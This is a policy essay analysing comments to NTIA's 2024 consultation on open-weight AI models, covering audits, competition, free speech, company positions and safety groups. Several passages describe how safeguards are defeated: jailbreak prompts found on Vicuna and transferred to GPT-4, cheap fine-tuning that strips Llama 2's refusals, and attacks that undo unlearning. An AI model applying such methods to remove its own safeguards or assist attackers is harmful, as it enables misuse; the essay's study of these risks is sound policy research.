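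CDT cited a study in which researchers tested language models with prompts written in African American English and in standard American English. GPT-4 was more likely to suggest a death sentence for a defendant whose statement was in African American English, even though models may show no overt racial bias in their replies. The researchers could not run all their tests on GPT-4 because OpenAI kept it closed.

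Open models can also help people study closed ones. Researchers used Vicuna, a chatbot built on Meta's Llama, to find prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and then tried those prompts on GPT-4. CDT counted this as a benefit to auditing. NTIA saw a risk in the same kind of work, warning that experiments on open weights can show attackers how to exploit closed models because the two share properties. Both are right, since auditors and attackers can use the same method.

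One reply to the audit argument is that developers could give the weights to vetted researchers under structured access instead of releasing them to the public. CDT answered that developers have an interest in who gets access. It said that technology platforms, including AI companies, had obstructed research that might reveal harm, and that a company that fails to protect people should not also decide who may investigate. This is a fair objection to voluntary access, but it is weaker against a law that requires access. CDT did not rule out such a law, which would raise the constitutional questions discussed below.

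NTIA agreed with almost all of the audit argument. It called weights, along with data and source code, "a critical piece of any accountability regime", and judged access to them necessary for most useful testing. It expected outside audits to help developers improve their next model, hold them to their own safety claims and prepare the public for harms. But it warned that a system of third-party evaluation may be hard to set up, partly because testers lack ways to describe how models fail.

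CDT also made a wider case for research access. It listed several kinds of work that closed models do not allow, including some methods of interpreting a model's inner workings and of watermarking its output. It cited a review of more than 400 papers on AI and medical imaging for COVID-19, in which almost all the best papers relied on open pretrained models. The correlation suggests that open models help research, but careful researchers may simply prefer models they can inspect. NTIA accepted that open weights let universities, non-profits and individuals take part in safety research. But it added that some developers might use the same weights without regard for safety, so the benefit to research would have to be weighed against the risk of a race to the bottom.

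### Whether weights alone are enough

The audit argument partly supports releasing more than weights. CDT pointed out that researchers could find child sexual abuse material in LAION, a dataset that developers use to train image models, only because the dataset was open. They could not have found it with access to a model's weights alone.

OTI said that publishing weights alone is not enough for transparency. Trivedi and Meysenburg preferred models whose developers also release code and disclose their data sources, their training methods and what they know of later effects. They ranked models on a four-step scale to show how hard it is to draw lines, and two of their own placements illustrate the difficulty. They put Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, among models without published weights, although xAI had released the weights of Grok-1 ten days earlier. They put Mixtral and Llama on the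 most open step, but acknowledged in a footnote that these models were difficult to place.

Open-source advocates also disagree about licences. CDT wrote favourably of licences that let anyone download a model but forbid certain uses. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software does not allow such restrictions, and the organisation sent NTIA a separate letter about its work on a definition for AI. Mozilla took a more practical approach: with Columbia University, it had convened experts, including CDT, to work out the advantages and drawbacks of releasing each component of a model to different audiences. Mozilla (2024) published the results as a resource for the consultation when it announced the joint letter.

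Because openness is hard to define, OTI and the Abundance Institute both wanted the law to treat open and closed models alike, but they favoured opposite policies. OTI wanted every foundation model to meet common rules on transparency and accountability. The Abundance Institute wanted the government to mostly leave models alone and regulate what people do with them.

NTIA agreed with OTI and CDT that weights alone are insufficient for more exhaustive testing. It also partly adopted OTI's policy position, since its recommendation on audits and disclosure covers dual-use foundation models generally, including those whose developers keep the weights private.

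### Competition

The competition argument is that few companies can afford to train a large model, so a market of closed models tends towards a handful of suppliers. Open weights let others skip the most expensive step. CDT cited two chatbots trained from Llama in 2023. Vicuna cost about $300 to train, and Alpaca cost under $600. Their developers reported results comparable to ChatGPT or its underlying model in preliminary tests.

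Open weights also make it easier to leave a supplier. A firm that customises a closed model through the developer's interface generally can't take the result elsewhere, but it can host an open model itself or move it between cloud companies. Firms that use these models complained to CDT in interviews that suppliers of closed models often changed their models and terms of service, which made it hard to keep products stable and honour contracts with clients.

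The Abundance Institute said it was building tools on Mixtral, which was cheap enough to allow more experiments per donated dollar, and that it did not want to depend on a company whose policies it might criticise. Its experience is modest but direct evidence that open models help small organisations. Chilson and Whitehair also made the broader claim that open models make competition between companies more even, citing research showing that generative AI helps less experienced workers most. That research compares workers, so it does not show that small firms gain on large ones.

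OTI raised the main doubt, citing a paper by David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker. They argue that open models may increase competition in some parts of the industry but leave the supply of computing power and specialised chips as concentrated as before. A startup with free weights still has to rent computers to run them. Chilson and Whitehair unintentionally conceded part of this when they predicted that, if good models became freely available, value would move to other things, naming computing first. They expected the gains to spread across the economy, but if a few companies dominate computing, those companies may collect much of the value.

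CDT acknowledged a similar risk, citing the history of software. Google's open-source Android and Chrome challenged Apple and Microsoft but also strengthened Google. A large company may likewise release a model to weaken rivals that sell one.

NTIA's executive summary states without qualification that open models "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers", but the report's fuller discussion of competition qualifies the claim. The comments better support the qualified version. They show that open weights make it cheaper to build products on a model and easier to switch suppliers, but not that they reduce the market power of the companies that own the chips and data centres.

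### Local use and control of distribution

CDT's privacy argument is that people who run a model on their own laptop or phone can keep their data there. The model may also respond faster and work without a connection. NTIA endorsed the privacy argument. It named confidentiality and data protection among the main benefits in its executive summary, and gave the example of security tools that analyse sensitive data without sending it to another company.

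Outsiders cannot monitor a model running on a private computer, so a government that wants to limit misuse has to intervene elsewhere. CDT suggested intervening where harmful material spreads, such as on social networks. It compared this to biological weapons, where controls on DNA synthesis laboratories may work better than controls on information. Safeguards inside a model are also fragile, and even well-intentioned fine-tuning can weaken them.

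The approach works best against disinformation, because a false story does little harm until many people see it. It works less well against fraud, since a scammer needs only one victim, and it does nothing about an image that someone makes and uses privately for blackmail. CDT also granted that open models may eventually produce more objectionable material than closed ones, if the companies behind closed models enforce their rules. OTI singled out computer-generated child sexual abuse material as a measurable harm that open models had already caused.

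NTIA agreed that the risk from harmful content depends on how well platforms stop it from spreading, but treated this as one of several factors. The agency also discussed what open weights contribute to making the content.

Other platforms host the models themselves. If GitHub is right that most online postings stay obscure, these platforms have some influence, because a model they do not carry is harder to find, at least until copies spread.

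### Regulating uses

Chilson and Whitehair made a purely free-market case for the Abundance Institute. They argued that regulators face a "knowledge problem" because a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to list, and its harms come from those uses. In their view, officials know most about a harm after someone has misused a model in a particular way, so the law should act at that point, against the person responsible. For example, a lender that uses a model to discriminate against a racial minority already breaks the law, whichever model it uses.

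Chilson and Whitehair compared models with electricity. The government regulates power stations for risks that arise from generating power, and nobody expects those rules to stop people burning down their houses through bad wiring. Other law deals with that, they wrote, through liability for injury, licensing of electricians, consumer protection, authority to recall products, and industry standards.

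The list weakens the argument. Electricians need a licence before they start work, so the law on using electricity includes precautions against harm. The power to recall a faulty product has no equivalent for open weights, because the developer cannot take them back. Punishing misuse afterwards also rests on the assumptions that the authorities can find the culprit and that the harm is small enough for compensation to be meaningful. Both assumptions are reasonable for a lender that discriminates against applicants but poor for an anonymous attacker who causes mass casualties.

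CDT agreed that enforcement at the point of use often works best, citing housing and credit, where specific laws already forbid discrimination. But it also accepted that a future open model might add a material risk of chemical, biological or nuclear attack, and asked the government to start developing ways to detect such a model, including better tests and continuous market monitoring. NTIA's July recommendations were close to this. NTIA did not adopt the Abundance Institute's position, and kept restrictions on access to models among the actions the government might eventually take.

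The groups also doubted that restrictions would achieve much abroad. Center for Data Innovation (2024), part of a think tank that signed the joint letter, cited encryption to argue that controls on a widely useful technology would fail to reduce the risk and would hurt American companies. CDT noted that several of the largest open models on a Hugging Face leaderboard came from China and only one, Llama 2, came from the United States. OTI thought hostile governments would prefer to build their own models, partly because they would fear hidden flaws in American ones. NTIA took the danger more seriously, warning that rival countries could use American weights to get round US controls on advanced chips, but it acknowledged that nobody knew how much open models add to foreign military research.

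### Code, weights and the First Amendment

The encryption dispute also left a legal precedent. In the 1990s the US government classed encryption software as a munition and restricted its export, including, in practice, its publication on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, and Peter Junger, a law professor, sued. The joint letter cites their cases in a footnote to its warning that limits on weights "may unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". CDT developed the constitutional argument over about eight pages, and the Abundance Institute made it most confidently. G.S. Hans's comment on export restrictions also discussed it.

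The argument has four steps:

1. Source code is speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.
2. Weights are enough like code to deserve the same protection.
3. A rule that requires the government's permission before publication is a "prior restraint", which courts presume to be unconstitutional.
4. The government must therefore show a real danger and a rule narrowly drawn to meet it.

The first step has good support. In *Bernstein*, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, compared cryptographers' use of source code with mathematicians' use of equations. But the Ninth Circuit later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it has no force as precedent. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

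The second step is the weakest, and CDT set out arguments on both sides of it. The *Bernstein* panel limited its ruling to source code, which it distinguished as code that humans are meant to read and understand, and no one can read weights. But CDT also argued that weights may be more expressive than encryption code, since they reflect a vast amount of human language and people can generate new text by running the model. It cited *Corley*, in which the Second Circuit observed that a novel written in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English.

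Chilson and Whitehair relied on an earlier district court ruling in the Bernstein litigation, issued in 1996. The judge compared code that only a machine can read to the roll of a player piano, which directs an instrument but still carries music. They argued that weights similarly communicate information to a computer.

In both comparisons, a machine recovers what a person expressed by composing the music on the piano roll or writing the novel. A developer does not compose a model's weights and usually does not know what the model will write for a given user. CDT anticipated this objection and appealed to the rights of the audience, because the Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive information. It cited an article by Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson that defends protection for AI output on that ground. Lemley and Henderson also signed the joint letter. The audience's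 right supports protecting output more strongly than it supports protecting the distribution of weights, since people could still get much the same text from a closed model.

Later court rulings have not settled the matter. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida issued an early ruling in a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's death. The judge let the company invoke its users' rights but declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

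The last two steps are also less secure than the comments suggest. The *Junger* court left open whether national security outweighed the interest in publishing, though CDT read the decision as a finding that the government had failed to justify its rules. The court sent the case back because the government had amended the regulations. It also chose a less demanding test than the one for prior restraints, because the rules aimed at what the software did. The *Corley* court accepted that code can be speech but still upheld an order forbidding a website to post a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. A court could treat weights the same way, as partly expressive but open to regulation for what they enable. Much would then depend on evidence of harm, which the policy debate lacked.

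CDT ranked the options for regulation by their legal risk under the First Amendment, without claiming that the amendment forbids all regulation. Licensing before release carried the most risk, though CDT thought a licensing scheme would have a better chance of being upheld if it had clear criteria, deadlines for a decision and prompt review by a judge. Rules on particular uses, such as hiring or lending, carried the least risk. The Abundance Institute went further and argued that strict scrutiny should apply to any requirement that developers train models to answer in ways the government prefers.

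NTIA did not treat the First Amendment as a bar to restrictions, since it kept them available for the future. It recommended none for the time being, so there was no rule to challenge. But it recommended that the government compel audits and disclosures "if appropriate", and CDT had warned that courts scrutinise compelled disclosure too. It is especially uncertain how a court would treat a duty to report to the government before release. The court might see it as pressure not to publish or as a reasonable way to learn of a danger. Two of CDT's main authorities on disclosure were appeals court rulings on social media laws in Florida and Texas. The Supreme Court set both aside on 1 July 2024, the month NTIA published its report.

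## Meta, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

None of the four companies asked NTIA to restrict the models that people could already download in March 2024, but they disagreed about future ones. Meta wanted as few restrictions as possible, while Google expected some future models to be too dangerous to release with open weights. OpenAI wanted developers of the most expensive models to assess them for catastrophic risk before release. Microsoft thought a model with certain weapons-related abilities might need a licence, whether or not its weights were public.

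Meta, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft paid to train their own models, while most of the open-source groups used or studied models that others had paid to train. The four companies also had the most money at stake, and those that ran models as a service could see how people misused them.

### Meta's warning about foreign competitors

Meta (2024) asked the government to minimise limits on open-source AI and to make "responsible open source" a central tenet of its foreign and trade policy. It wanted NIST and the new US AI Safety Institute to develop common tests, but thought the government should not require a particular benchmark until experts agreed on one. It also asked for bipartisan federal legislation so that companies would not face different rules across the country.

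Meta mainly argued that if American companies could not publish their weights, foreign developers would take their place and the world would build on models that did not reflect American values. It named Tencent's Hunyuan, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen from China, and Falcon from the United Arab Emirates. It also cited the export controls on encryption in early web browsers, which the government largely rolled back, and the American rules on dealing with Huawei, which discouraged some US firms from helping to set 5G standards.

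The list of rivals shows that other countries could build strong models, though the performance figures were the makers' own claims, as Meta's footnote makes clear. It is weaker evidence that American restrictions would help those rivals, because Hunyuan and Ernie were closed models at the time and their makers were competing without releasing the weights. The Huawei example concerns meetings where engineers agree on technical standards, which is quite different from publishing a model. The encryption example is more similar, because the government tried to limit the spread of software that foreigners could also write.

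Meta also argued that closed models create "an illusion of security". Thieves can steal the weights or careless employees can leak them, and then only the developer knows the model well enough to respond. When a model is open, outsiders look for its faults from the start. Meta gave the example of BlenderBot 2, an early chatbot that researchers tricked into remembering false information. Meta then made BlenderBot 3 more resistant to such tricks. Developers working with Llama 2 had also reported dozens of bugs and possible improvements.

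Both examples concern the next version of a model. Meta conceded that the developer of an open model cannot patch it like ordinary software. It also said it knew of no technical way to regain control of released weights that a determined and well-resourced actor could not overcome. These admissions are more credible than Meta's forecasts about China because they went against its interests.

Meta did not promise to release everything. It had given only a small group of researchers access to AudioBox, an audio generator that could impersonate voices, and had withheld a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. It did not publish the training data for its main models and opposed any requirement to share such data with third parties. It also warned that publishing a model might not make business sense "at first, or even at all", because of the cost of training. It cited an estimate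 that the next generation of language models would cost more than $1 billion each within a few years.

Meta earned nearly all its revenue from advertising in 2024, so it lost few sales by giving Llama away, and doing so put pressure on companies that charged for their models. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, made much the same point that July in an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, where he wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business. The Llama 2 licence addressed the main case in which giving the model away might hurt Meta, by requiring any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

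### OpenAI's assessments for expensive models

OpenAI (2024) began by describing its past releases. In 2019 it released GPT-2 in stages, from smaller versions to larger ones, because it was unsure whether people would use the model for things like phishing. It published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. A year later it kept the more capable GPT-3 behind a programming interface, or API, for two reasons that it quoted to NTIA: fees would help pay for research, and the company could respond to misuse more easily if it could still adjust access.

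OpenAI described open weights and APIs as "tools for achieving beneficial AI" and said the best American AI industry would include both. It wanted developers to assess models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create for catastrophic risk, and to put safeguards in place before release if the risk was high. Cheaper models would be exempt because they were less likely to be dangerous and testing could consume much of a small developer's budget. Few models, if any, would have met this threshold in March 2024, since even GPT-4 had cost only about $100 million. OpenAI mainly wanted the government to help with the science of testing, such as by bringing together experts to agree on which cyberattacks to test for. It supported the voluntary approach of the US AI Safety Institute.

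The assessment would apply equally to open and closed models but affect them differently. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, rated models from Low to Critical. The company would not deploy a model rated High unless safeguards brought the risk down to Medium. The developer of a closed model can try to meet that condition with filters and account monitoring, but a developer that publishes its weights cannot rely on such measures.

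OpenAI acknowledged the difference. It said that if a future model posed severe risks, an open release might depend on making the outside world more resilient, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to the model. OpenAI might therefore be able to sell a dangerous model through its API while a rival that wanted to release an equally dangerous one openly had to wait for public defences it did not control. The imbalance comes from the technology rather than from OpenAI, but it favours OpenAI, which earned its money from ChatGPT subscriptions and API fees. However, OpenAI told NTIA that the difference mattered little for the time being, since it did not rate even its best models as especially risky.

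### The state-linked hackers

OpenAI's main evidence for keeping some weights private came from an operation it had announced with Microsoft in February 2024. The two companies had found hackers working for foreign governments who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI identified five groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups used the models for tasks such as translating technical papers, debugging code and drafting phishing messages before OpenAI closed their accounts.

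OpenAI told NTIA that finding and closing the hackers' accounts "would not have been possible" if it had released the weights widely, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without contacting the company. That is true of the method OpenAI used. It found the accounts because the hackers' requests passed through its servers, and it could close them because the groups depended on its service.

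It is less clear how much harm the operation prevented. OpenAI said in its announcement that the groups' activity was consistent with earlier tests, in which GPT-4 gave hackers only limited help beyond what they could get from public non-AI tools. The groups could also have opened new accounts under other names or moved to another company's model. Open models such as Llama 2 and Mixtral were already available, and if they were good enough for translation and debugging, losing access to GPT-4 would have been little more than a nuisance. Closing accounts hinders hackers more when the closed model is much better than any model they can download.

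NTIA instead concluded from the same episode that adversaries use closed models anyway. Meta had already predicted, in general terms, that hostile states would use both open weights and closed models available through an API. The episode supports at least that claim. Even if a government kept every weight private, foreign intelligence services could still use the technology as long as companies sold access to the public.

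Publishing the weights could still add to the risk. A hacker who uses a model through an account risks discovery and may lose access at any time, and having the weights avoids both problems. We cannot infer the size of this added risk from the mere fact that hackers used closed models. They may have chosen GPT-4 because it was the best model available, and some might have preferred an equally good open model for its privacy if one had existed.

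Counting known cases can't settle the matter either. Misuse of a closed model leaves records with the company that runs it, while misuse of an open model on a private computer usually leaves none. The discovery of five groups using OpenAI's service could mean that hackers prefer closed models, or only that OpenAI could detect them. Estimating the added risk would require knowing how much the models helped, how quickly the groups regained access, and whether open models served them equally well. OpenAI's comment doesn't include this information, and it can't be inferred from the hackers' choice of model.

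OpenAI's inference is stronger on what a company can do after misuse begins, while NTIA's is stronger against the idea that adversaries can't access closed models. Neither inference is enough on its own to decide on restrictions. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner in the operation, did not mention it in its comment.

### Google and a presumption against release

Google charged for access to its leading model, Gemini. In February 2024, five weeks before the comment deadline, it began giving away a family of smaller, open-weight models called Gemma. In *Google unveils new family of open-source AI models called Gemma*, Kahn (2024) described them as competition for Meta and several start-ups.

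Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) went furthest of the four in saying that some weights should stay private. Google foresaw models whose strong skills in deception, manipulation, cyberattacks or self-replication "may necessitate a presumption against the open release of their weights". It did not think existing open models posed an immediate danger of this kind. It saw signs of misuse in some, but believed the benefits of many open models still significantly outweighed the risks.

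Google suggested that developers offer the most capable models through an API or a similar controlled service "for an extended period of time without major safety incidents" before publishing the weights. It did not define "extended" or "major". Months of supervised use would provide some of the missing evidence before an irreversible release, by showing what people try to do with a model and revealing abilities the developer had missed. Developers would learn much less about what people can do after removing the safeguards, which Google listed among the special risks of open weights.

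The procedure would have been easy for Google to follow, since it already sold models through its cloud service. A university laboratory would have to build such a service or pay someone to run one. Gemma came in versions with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, both below NTIA's size threshold, and Gemini was already closed. The presumption Google proposed would therefore have changed nothing about its own releases in 2024. It may still be a good idea, but Google's support doesn't show that it would be cheap for others.

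Google reported that its staff fine-tuned Gemma to make it as likely as possible to misbehave, then measured how close it came to dangerous abilities in weapons, cyberattacks and copying itself without human help. The results raised no concerns. Testing the model only with its safeguards intact would have missed what a malicious user could do after downloading it. OpenAI recommended the same kind of test in its comment. If developers generally adopted it, NTIA or another agency could judge a proposed release by the test results for both the original and altered models.

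Google also raised a risk that other comments mention less often, which is that people may connect several open models into a combination more dangerous than its parts. A developer who tests one model at a time would not notice this danger. The concern resembles the objection that marginal reasoning overlooks small additions that accumulate. Google still accepted marginal reasoning, and told NTIA not to base policy on the chance that a criminal will use a language model as a search engine.

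Google wanted the law to hold responsible whoever is closest to the final use of a product, because the developer of an open model cannot check what others do with it. Like the Abundance Institute's proposal to regulate uses, this rule would help little against anonymous criminals, and it would shield Google from most claims over Gemma. But Google also said that developers of open models should have to follow good safety practice.

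Google stated its caution about government action most clearly in a footnote, where it asked the Commerce Department to be careful about restricting releases before government, industry and civil society had agreed on more precise definitions. Until then, Google said, developers should weigh the risks and benefits themselves. It wanted governments involved in setting the thresholds, above all for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. So Google presumed that the industry would develop a standard with others, and it did not ask NTIA to recommend a ban.

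### Microsoft on definitions and weapons

Microsoft (2024) spent much of its comment on definitions, including what counts as "published" under American export regulations. The regulations do not cover published technology, and a model qualifies only if it is publicly available without limits on its further distribution. Microsoft worried that a model under a licence such as OpenRAIL, which forbids certain harmful uses, might not qualify. Future export controls could then apply to developers who tried to discourage misuse but not to those who attached no conditions. Microsoft asked NTIA to raise this with the Bureau of Industry and Security.

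For most risks, Microsoft wanted voluntary standards and assessments that considered marginal risk. It thought regulating open-source development directly would be difficult and likely to hamper research. It preferred laws against harmful uses, such as making intimate images of people without their consent, and stricter rules for high-risk uses of any kind of model. It suggested a staged release if wide distribution was itself the problem.

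Microsoft made an exception for weapons of mass destruction. It reasoned that wide distribution mostly makes misuse more likely, but that a chemical, biological or nuclear attack could do so much harm that the government should step in even if few people had the model. An agency such as the Department of Energy would define the dangerous abilities, and a model that had them might need a licence or face export restrictions. These obligations could also apply to closed models, including those Microsoft sold, which makes this the least self-serving proposal in the four comments. Microsoft was tentative, saying that such abilities "could trigger" obligations, and did not ask NTIA to recommend them.

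Microsoft's most concrete request was that the government use its purchasing to encourage secure development practices for foundation models, as a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity had done for software. This would influence companies that sell to the government or hope to, but not a developer who posts a model for free and sells nothing.

Microsoft could make money from both open and closed models. It had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and sold OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service, where customers could also run Llama 2. It had also released small open models, such as Phi-2. A rule that favoured either kind would have harmed part of its business. These interests fit its preference for judging each model by its abilities and uses.

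### Smaller firms and trade associations

Open weights mattered more to Databricks's business. Its customers pay to adapt models on its data platform, and a good free model gives them something to adapt. Databricks released its own open model, DBRX, on 27 March 2024, the day comments were due. It told NTIA to allow open weights even for the most capable models, and in doing so defended its own product.

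Stability AI depended on open weights even more. The London company was known for Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, and earned money from an API and paid memberships for commercial users. A rule that would have been a minor expense for Google might have threatened Stability AI's main product. But the company was already in financial trouble, and its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive a few days before the comment deadline. Its difficulties suggest that open weights may not sustain competition, because a developer can attract millions of users with a free model and still struggle to pay for the next one. Both firms, like Meta, also answered NTIA's question about how far open models trail closed ones.

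Among the trade associations, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) welcomed NTIA's recognition that open models could help "less resourced actors" to grow, but complained about the short comment period, which it and other associations had asked NTIA to extend. BSA, which wanted the government to hold off, counted Microsoft among its members, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represented Google and Meta, so all three firms were represented in the docket by an association as well as by their own comments. SIIA, which submitted *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024), had about 375 member companies.

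### What OpenAI and Meta released later

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it fine-tuned the larger model for biology and hacking, as a capable attacker might, and reported that even the altered model did not reach its High rating. OpenAI had recommended this kind of test to NTIA. It had also told NTIA that it saw a place for both open and closed releases, and it kept its flagship GPT-5, released two days after the open models, closed.

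OpenAI's release of gpt-oss gives readers less reason to dismiss its earlier praise of open weights as politeness, but it does not show that safety concerns had held the company back. In January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. That sounds like a change of mind under pressure from a competitor, which would not mean that OpenAI had lied earlier. An outsider cannot tell from the release alone which reasons mattered most to the company in 2024.

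Meta moved away from open weights in April 2026, when it introduced Muse Spark, the successor to its open Llama 4, and kept the weights private. Axios covered the launch in *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*. Meta partly returned to open weights in August with the release of Muse Glimmer. The Hindustan Times reported in *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* that Zuckerberg had urged the United States to lower its barriers to open models.

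Meta's comment says in its opening pages that open source is in the company's "corporate DNA", but it also reserves the right to keep a model private for business reasons. Meta therefore did not break its word with Muse Spark, even if the decision looks like a reversal of those opening pages. Muse Glimmer likewise does not prove that Meta had believed all along in the public benefits it described. Meta's costs, rivals and leadership had all changed in the two years since the comment, so both decisions are better evidence of what suited the company in 2026 than of what it believed when it wrote to the NTIA.

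Meta warned that restrictions would make the United States lose its lead in open models, and it asked the government not to interfere. Its later decision to keep Muse Spark closed weakens that argument, because the government had imposed no general ban on publishing weights. A company that is free to publish weights may still have no reason to do so. The supply of American open models therefore depended on the business plans of a few firms as well as on NTIA's recommendations.

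## Safety and security groups that asked for limits

Seven of the commenters that NTIA cites treated open weights mainly as a safety or national security problem. They were the Center for AI Policy, the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society, the Transformative Futures Institute, the research organisation RAND, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and Anthony Barrett, who works on AI risk management at the University of California, Berkeley. None of them sold models, so they largely lacked the commercial motives that complicate the companies' comments.

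The seven groups' proposals ranged from a legal ban on publishing the most dangerous models to a slower release process that developers could adopt voluntarily. RAND also described benefits of open weights.

### From a legal bar to a slower release

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, was the firmest of these groups. It wanted to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available, and it also wanted better methods of monitoring AI and forecasting when highly capable systems might arrive. Officials would need such forecasts because they can stop a release only if they know about the model beforehand.

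About two weeks later the centre published a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which showed how such a policy might work. The developer of a very advanced system would need a permit from a new federal agency and would be liable for serious harm. The bill sorted systems by level of concern and applied its strictest rules only to the most capable. Developers would have to satisfy the agency first, whereas Bommasani and his co-signatories wanted critics of open models to prove the danger.

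Barrett asked for a staged release, with weights published only after a trouble-free period of controlled access. His proposal followed voluntary guidance he had helped write at Berkeley in 2023, which reserves the longest and deepest testing for the largest and most capable models. Google proposed nearly the same sequence to NTIA, but Barrett had no cloud service that stood to gain from it, so his support is better evidence that the idea has merit.

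The Transformative Futures Institute favoured structured access. In the passage NTIA quotes, it suggested that developers serve a wide range of users through an API while still being able to block dangerous content and continue testing the model. Barrett's sequence ends with published weights if all goes well, but a developer could run an API indefinitely. Most people only want to use a model, which an API lets them do, but it does not let a hospital keep its records in-house. Auditors would also get only black-box access unless the developer made a separate arrangement with them.

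In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the national security think tank CNAS, Withers (2024) suggested a threshold that depends on what other countries can do. As long as the American lead lasted, the government might encourage the spread of models "near or slightly ahead of Chinese equivalents" and discourage the spread of the most advanced American ones. NTIA's endnotes cite this comment sometimes under CNAS's name and sometimes under Caleb Withers's, so they appear to cite 52 separate commenters when there are 51.

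RAND told NTIA that anyone trying to control open models should consider which foreign actors could re-create equally capable ones, and that coordination with foreign partners would be critical. It also said open models might increase competition, depending on how good they are and how much it costs firms of different sizes to adapt and run them.

The positions of the other two groups are less clear. NTIA quotes the Future of Life Institute on the range of access that developers call "open", and The Future Society on pornographic images made with offshoots of Stable Diffusion. Neither quotation asks for a restriction, but both groups had published broader policy proposals in 2023. The institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* called for mandatory third-party audits, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and measures to prevent and trace model leaks. Leaked weights are as hard to recall as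 published ones, so the concern about leaks extends to open models. The Future Society, writing about the European Union's AI Act, wanted developers' duties to increase with a model's generality and capability.

The Future Society took its example of pornographic images from the paper by Kapoor and colleagues. So at least one safety group used the academics' research as evidence of harm, even though no safety group appears in NTIA's endnote on support for marginal risk.

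### Why publishing differs from selling access

These commenters gave mostly the same reasons, and Withers explained them most fully. The filters and monitoring that protect a model behind an API run on the provider's servers, so the only safeguard that comes with downloaded weights is the model's training to refuse certain requests.

In their October 2023 study *BadLlama*, Pranav Gade and colleagues tested that safeguard and removed Llama 2-Chat 13B's safety training for less than $200. According to Withers, such results occur because safety training has largely failed to remove a model's underlying abilities. It makes the model less likely to use them on request, and further training can reverse that.

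The *BadLlama* result is easy to exaggerate, because removing refusals from Llama 2 exposes abilities the model already has and doesn't add new ones. NTIA could therefore accept the finding and still maintain that no current model offered more help with weapons than the internet did. The safety groups' case in 2024 depended on later models. If one of those could do serious damage, and its refusals were just as cheap to remove, its safety training would do little to stop a determined attacker.

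Further training can also add abilities, and on this point Withers worried more about states than about amateurs. He thought sophisticated hacking tools had yet to emerge partly because little of the most relevant training data, such as working exploits and records of how people developed them, was public. A government may have such data of its own. He wanted the United States to assess regularly whether adversaries held private datasets that could make a leading model dangerous. The tests that Google and OpenAI described, in which a developer's own staff try to make a model misbehave, could miss this danger because the staff may lack the data that a foreign intelligence service would use.

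Withers pointed out that people may find new techniques that bring out abilities nobody noticed before the release. A test at release therefore gives a minimum estimate of what people will eventually be able to do with the weights, which nobody can recall.

Withers also conceded that the effect of any one model's weights diminishes as developers publish more capable models. An attacker in 2026, for example, has little reason to choose Llama 2. But an old release becomes unimportant only because a stronger one has replaced it, so the concession is less reassuring about open weights in general.

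NTIA agreed with nearly all of this reasoning and added that harmful changes to a model may be hard to monitor unless someone uploads the altered version. But it did not always use the comments carefully. Barrett had warned that open models pose unique risks because people can remove their safeguards relatively easily. NTIA cited that warning in an endnote to a sentence about how accessible weights help regulators and researchers oversee AI, which is close to the opposite point.

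### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

NTIA mentioned one technical remedy, in which a developer weakens a model's ability to produce dangerous information before publishing the weights. The agency added that researchers had a limited understanding of how well different safeguards work. They have learned much since then, and most of their results support the safety groups.

A month after NTIA's report, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues published *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They trained models against simulated attackers so that later fine-tuning would not restore a dangerous ability, and reported that the protection lasted through hundreds of training steps, each of which makes one small adjustment to the weights. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined defences of this type and found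 that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat protections that had looked durable. This weakness is serious because an attacker who has the weights can privately try one method after another until something works.

Other researchers tested "unlearning", which tries to erase particular knowledge from a trained model. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Zora Che and colleagues reported that they could undo the leading methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. Unlearning had apparently made the knowledge harder to reach without removing it from the weights.

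Kyle O'Brien and colleagues had more success by intervening before training. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), they removed text about biological threats from the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about such threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. An attacker has to teach such a model the missing knowledge, which takes more work than uncovering knowledge it already has.

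The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or connected the model to a search tool. An adversary with a large private dataset of the kind Withers described might also be able to restore what the developer had left out. Filtering probably works better against biological dangers than against hacking, because a general-purpose model can do without detailed knowledge of pathogens, while hacking skills overlap with the ordinary programming skills that many customers want.

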